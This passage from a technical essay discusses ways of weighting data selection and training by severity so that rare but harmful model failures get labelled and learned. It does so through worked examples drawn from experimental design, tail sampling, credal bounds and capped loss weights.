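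| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Matching the selection to the weighted loss cut that loss by a third. It also left the plain squared error higher than random selection did, because the method concentrated its labels on the peaks. On three small real data sets, each rule also did best on the loss it targeted.

In three classification tasks, two classes had a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1. The weighted rule favoured the heavily weighted classes and lowered the weighted loss. But every run began with five labelled examples of each class, so these tests don't show what happens when the severe class is missing from the seed set.

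Adding severity to the selection rule makes it account for harm, but the rule still relies on the model's probabilities, which can be confidently wrong. If the model gives a severity-10,000 failure a probability of one in 100 million, the label's calculated value to the overseer is only 0.0001, even if the failure happens one time in twenty.

Scoring labels one at a time can also miss their combined value when each label shows only one attempt at a prompt that users will send again. Suppose there is a 2% chance that B's prompt fails one time in twenty and a 98% chance that it never fails, for an average failure rate of 0.001. The overseer blocks it. After one clean attempt, the estimated failure rate is still 0.00095, so the overseer keeps blocking, and a failure would only strengthen the case for blocking. A single label can't change the decision, so its value is zero. After 46 clean attempts,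 allowing the prompt has a lower expected loss than blocking it, and after 100 clean attempts the expected loss from allowing it is 0.06. Like most active learning, Huang and colleagues' method looks only one label ahead, and they point out that a fully optimal method would plan the whole sequence. For rare outcomes on ordinary inputs, a practical compromise is to score a block of repeated attempts together.

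### Reducing the worst uncertainties

Experimental designers guard against neglect in a different way, by no longer judging a design by its average. Log-determinant coverage already limits the largest variance in a linear model, but it provides no easy way to mark one direction as more dangerous than another. Huan and colleagues note that D-optimal designs stay the same under linear changes of the parameters. Measuring the dangerous direction in units that make its errors look a hundred times as large would therefore not change which examples the method chooses.

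Criteria that add up variances do respond to such weights. The trace criterion that Han and colleagues used for preference data gave 3.1% of the labels to a direction with a frequency weight of 0.001. If errors in that direction are 10,000 times as severe as other errors, multiplying frequency by severity raises the weight to 10, and the direction gets 76% of the labels. This weight combines frequency and severity much as expected harm does.

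R-optimality sits between the average and the worst case. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, describe it as a way of controlling the tail of the predictive variance across inputs. If $v_\pi(x)$ is the variance of the prediction at $x$ under design $\pi$, the designer minimises

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(v_\pi(x)\big),$$

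where the tail consists of the inputs with the most uncertain predictions. Suppose 95 inputs have a variance of 1 and five have a variance of 9. The average is 1.4, the average over the worst tenth is 5, and the maximum is 9. A design that looks good on average can do badly by the stricter measures, so a handful of poorly covered inputs can no longer disappear into the mean. But the tail here is a tail of ignorance. A joke that the model can't predict counts as much as an equally unpredictable reply about an overdose.

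Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, leave more room for severity. In their main example, a pollutant enters a channel from a source of unknown shape, and the designer places sensors to predict its concentration at 20 points downstream. The objective has three layers:

$$U(\pi) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{data}}\Big[\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{places}}\big[\,\mathcal{D}(q_j \mid \text{data},\pi)\,\big]\Big].$$

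The innermost term, $\mathcal D$, measures how uncertain the predicted concentration $q_j$ at point $j$ would be after the measurements. $\mathcal R_{\text{places}}$ combines these uncertainties across the 20 points, and $\mathcal R_{\text{data}}$ combines the results across all the measurements the sensors might return. The designer can use an average or a CVaR for each of these two outer layers. $\mathcal D$ can count unexpectedly high concentrations more than low ones, and importance weights can make a town's water intake count more than an empty stretch of bank.

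There were 50 possible sensor sites. The design chosen for information about the source spread its measurements over four of them and placed almost none at a site just downstream of the source, where some of the risk-aware designs placed most of theirs. According to the paper's abstract, the information-based design was statistically indistinguishable from a random allocation, but in the detailed results it performed close to the best of the random designs. It still did clearly worse than the designs aimed at the downstream concentrations.

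The quantity a design targeted mattered more than its risk preference. One successful design measured uncertainty by the standard deviation and used plain averages at the outer two layers. Using a design made for a different risk preference raised the objective by at most 20 to 25%, less than targeting the source did. All the designs became more alike when the pollutant spread more by diffusion than by the current. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing data with the harmful outcome in mind, but weaker evidence for any particular way of weighting the tail.

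A designer also has to check which risk a "risk-aware" method reduces. Shen and Huan's own criterion subtracts a penalty for variability from the expected information gain:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[\text{gain}].$$

Penalizing variability in information gain protects against running an experiment that teaches very little. For rare failures it can make the neglect worse, because it treats the rare, surprising discovery that a safety team hopes for as undesirable variability. Suppose the aim is to learn the outcome of a case. A label on A always gives 0.69 nats, so it carries no penalty. A label on B gives 6.9 nats one time in a thousand and almost nothing otherwise, so with $\lambda = 1$ its score falls from 0.008 to −0.04.

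### Sampling training examples from the tail

When the labels already exist, how often the model trains on each example can depend on the example's severity. Curi and colleagues explain why it works badly to minimise the CVaR by drawing ordinary random batches and ignoring every loss below a threshold. If the tail is the worst 1%, a batch of 100 examples contains one useful example on average, and the formula multiplies its gradient by 100. Training becomes so unstable that it needs a much smaller step size.

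Their method instead treats training as a game between a learner and a sampler. The sampler draws example $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the learner takes an ordinary training step on it. The sampler then observes the loss $L_i$ and raises that example's weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta L_i/q_i}.$$

Dividing by $q_i$ makes up for examples the sampler rarely draws. A cap limits each example's probability of being drawn to at most $1/\alpha$ times its probability under uniform sampling. The sampler starts by drawing all the examples about equally often and gradually concentrates on those with high losses.

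In one comparison, the method took 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, and ordinary training took 9. The version with the threshold never got past 70%. When Curi and colleagues made some image classes much smaller than others in training but not in testing, tail sampling gave better test accuracy than the alternatives. The advantage was small for a network that could fit nearly all its training examples. They suggest that such a network brings every training loss close to zero, which leaves no tail to sample.

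These experiments used the ordinary training loss. To include harm, a developer could rank examples by $s_i L_i$ and leave the learner's step unchanged. Suppose a data set has 10,000 examples, the tail holds 100, and the hundredth-highest ordinary loss is 0.7. A recorded failure with a severity of 10,000 would then stay in the tail until the model gave it a probability above 99.99%. The cap would still limit how often that failure was sampled, so severity would affect which examples are sampled more often without letting one dominate training. Curi and colleagues did not test this version.

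In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with Curi and colleagues' tail sampling on medical images, with and without artificial damage. Löhr and colleagues' method did as well or better on the tail of the losses at every level of damage, and the gap tended to widen as the damage increased.

They explain the difference with a simulated emergency department that uses the following costs.

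| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

In an experiment by Löhr and colleagues, the training data included only about 6 of 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms. SQwash, another method that trains on the worst losses, avoided the worst decisions as long as the data included at least a few of these patients. When the researchers removed them all, SQwash failed just as the ordinary model did. Tail sampling can repeat severe examples as often as necessary, but only if the data set contains them.

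For each patient, Löhr and colleagues' method estimates a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The range covers the probabilities that fit the similar training examples, and is wide when there are few such examples. The method then picks the action with the best worst case over that range. This lowered the CVaR of the costs from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97.

A driving example makes the range easy to calculate. A short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash. If the data record no crashes after $k$ visits to a square, the point estimate is zero, and even a planner that minimises CVaR drives straight through. The upper end of the plausible range is

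$$\bar p = 1 - 0.15^{1/k},$$

which is 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The planner that used this upper end took the long way round and never crashed. The caution is affordable only because the data include a thousand visits to every ordinary square. With only a few visits to each, the long route would look dangerous too.

The same bound could improve the overseer's selection rule, although Löhr and colleagues use it only for decisions. If the model gives a failure a probability of one in 100 million but has data on only 20 comparable cases, the upper end is 0.09. With a severity of 10,000, the value of a label rises from 0.0001 to 0.91. The score then depends on how much evidence supports the model's confidence and on which cases count as comparable. A request to poison a colleague would get no extra attention if its features grouped it with thousands of requests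 about rats.

### Listing the severe cases

A team that already knows which failures it wants to prevent can collect examples of them in a target set and select training data that improves the model's performance on that set. Class quotas similarly direct selection toward whole classes, but a target set can also direct it toward specific cases within a class, such as flatbed trailers among vehicles.

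The gradient version follows from a first-order approximation. Let $L_T$ be the total loss on the target set, with each case weighted by its severity, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of a candidate example. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on that example,

$$L_T(\theta-\eta\, g(x)) \;\approx\; L_T(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_T(\theta)\cdot g(x), \qquad L_T = \sum_j s_j\,\ell_j .$$

The best candidate is the one with the largest dot product $\nabla L_T\cdot g(x)$, which depends on the direction of the candidate's gradient as well as its length. A candidate with a gradient of length 10 at right angles to $\nabla L_T$ scores zero, while one with a gradient of length 0.5 in the same direction as $\nabla L_T$ gets a positive score.

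*SIMILAR*, a 2021 method for image classifiers, is an earlier version of the idea. It selects images by their similarity to a small set from a rare class. *GradAlign* (2026) uses gradients to choose training problems for language models in reinforcement learning. A team that applied this approach to rare harmful answers would have to put the harmful answers themselves in the target set. If the target set contains only the prompts and all the sampled attempts are safe, the rewards give no gradient for the selector to use.

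People can also rate the consequences of errors example by example. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose this for software that reads traffic lights. Mistaking a red light for green is usually worse than the reverse, and the danger depends on what else is in the picture, such as a pedestrian crossing. An annotator rates the consequences of a misreading as negligible, light, severe or fatal, and then notes anything visible that might cause one, such as bad weather or a blocked camera. The criticality score is

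$$\text{criticality} = s\sum_k f_k\, e_k ,$$

where $s$ is the severity rating, $f_k$ is 1 if factor $k$ is present and 0 if not, and $e_k$ is the amount that experts assign to that factor. A second model learns to predict the ratings for images that nobody has labelled. The selection rule combines this score with uncertainty, unfamiliarity and how ambiguous the image looks to people.

The score doesn't use the traffic-light model's own probability, so a confident mistake can still rank high. But if the annotator sees nothing that might cause a misreading, the sum is zero, and so is the criticality, even if the rating is "fatal". A clear picture of a red light would therefore score zero even if the model misreads it for a reason the annotator can't see. Giving every image a small minimum exposure would fix this. The work is a position paper that describes its proposal in detail and plans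 an experiment, but it has no evidence that the ranking prevents accidents.

### When the severity is a guess

Someone has to assign a severity before seeing the failure, and the guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. How much this error matters depends on the selection rule. In case B, the label is worth 0.999 to the overseer for any severity above 999. A guess of 2,000 and a guess of a billion therefore lead to the same choice, since the overseer would block the case with either guess. If the rule uses entropy times severity instead, the score rises in proportion to the guess.

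This protection disappears when blocking is impractical or impossible, because the value of the label then equals the expected harm, which scales with severity. Jakeman and colleagues recommend computing a design for each plausible preference and comparing the results. This takes little extra computing in their method because every design uses the same simulations. A safety team could do the same by ranking its pool under low, middle and high severities. Candidates near the top of all three rankings are safe choices, and where the rankings disagree, a better estimate of the harm would be worth getting.

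An accurate severity estimate doesn't help much if the probability estimate has a larger error. Tail forecasts can estimate the probability better than the raw count does, but they can also be far too low when the sample lacks a kind of input. Broad categories like Rajendran and colleagues' four ratings may therefore be precise enough, provided that their scores reflect how much the categories differ in harm. For example, if "severe" scores 2 and "fatal" scores 3, two severe errors count for more than a death.

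### A few examples that dominate training

Severity causes a different problem when it multiplies the training loss. If one example in a batch of 1,000 has a weight of 10,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, that example has 91% of the total weight. The batch's effective sample size is then about 1.2, by the standard measure that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. If the label on the heavily weighted example is wrong, the model mostly learns the mistake.

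Weather forecasters limit this by capping the weights. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, trained HRRRCast, a US storm forecasting model. More than 90% of its training samples contain only weak events, so an ordinary squared error mostly rewards getting those right. They used a weight that is about 1 for common values, starts rising smoothly at about four standard deviations from normal, and levels off at 3 at about ten. They applied it only to rainfall and radar reflectivity, the strength of the radar echo from a storm. They avoided weights that grow without limit because these can destabilise training or produce unrealistically intense forecasts.

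Carpenter and colleagues report that the weighting improved forecasts of intense events without worsening forecasts of common ones. But for the strongest radar echoes, a single HRRRCast forecast was still slightly less accurate, point by point, than the conventional physics-based model. The average of several HRRRCast forecasts did better.

A weight capped at 3 can't reflect a severity of 10,000. In the batch above, the cap would reduce the heavy example's share from 91% to 0.3%. But the cap is needed only in training. A team can use the full severity to decide which cases people label, since labeling a case doesn't distort any gradient, and then train on the results with modest weights. To give a severe failure more influence than the cap allows, the team can collect many different examples of it instead of increasing the weight of one. This also makes a single wrong label less damaging.

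Huang and colleagues warn against putting the weights only into the training loss. Doing so also changes the model's predictions of new labels, and the selection rule still doesn't target the weighted loss. The weights have to enter the selection score too.

### The cost to ordinary cases

Weighting by severity is meant to give up some average performance. In Huang and colleagues' test, the weighted rule's plain squared error was more than four times the unweighted rule's, which is worthwhile only if errors at the peaks really matter exponentially more. A fair comparison counts the total harm, including harm from ordinary mistakes. In the emergency department, sending every patient to intensive care avoids sending a septic patient home, but it incurs a penalty of 8 for every healthy patient.

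Average performance can also fall unnecessarily. If one in ten selected examples is a failure but only one in a thousand deployment inputs is, a model trained on the selection may overestimate the failure rate about a hundredfold. An overseer who trusted those probabilities would block far too much. A team that knows how it drew the examples can correct the probabilities with importance weights or check them against a random sample. It can also cap the share of the labeling budget that goes to severe cases, which guarantees some labels for ordinary ones.

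### What a reserved random sample adds

A target set directs the selection only towards failures that somebody has put in it. If an unlisted failure has a gradient at right angles to everything in the set, it scores zero, however severe it is. A team can search for more failures to add, but the search will also miss some.

A reserved random sample gives every candidate some chance of selection, whatever its score. A few hundred random labels will probably include examples from a neglected group that makes up about 1% of the candidates, as in the hate-speech pool, but much rarer groups still need a deliberate search.

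The random sample also tests the probabilities that the other rules depend on. Suppose a team labels 300 random inputs that the model considers less than 0.1% likely to fail. If the model is right, the team should see at most 0.3 failures on average. If it sees three, which would happen by luck only about 0.4% of the time, the model is overconfident and the real rate is probably closer to 1%. Raising the failure probability of an input with a severity of 10,000 from the model's estimate of one in a million to 1% would increase the value of its label to the overseer from 0.01 to 0.99.

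Finding no failures is less informative. If 300 random inputs contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With a severity of 10,000, this allows an expected harm of up to 100 per input. Lowering that limit to 1 would take about 30,000 labeled random inputs with no failures.

The reserve also makes it easier to correct for the bias of the other labels. If a tenth of all draws come from the whole pool at random, every candidate has at least a tenth of the chance of selection it would have under random sampling. The importance weights that correct for the selection therefore never exceed 10, which limits how far a single unexpected failure can shift the estimate.

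How many labels to reserve for random draws depends on how many severe cases could be found by targeting those labels instead. Ellison and colleagues draw a quarter of their training prompts at random. In a pool with 100 known B-type cases and a budget of 1,000 labels, reserving a quarter leaves 750 labels, more than enough to cover all 100. The reserve is a greater sacrifice when severe candidates outnumber the labels, because each random draw then takes the place of a case already suspected to be severe.
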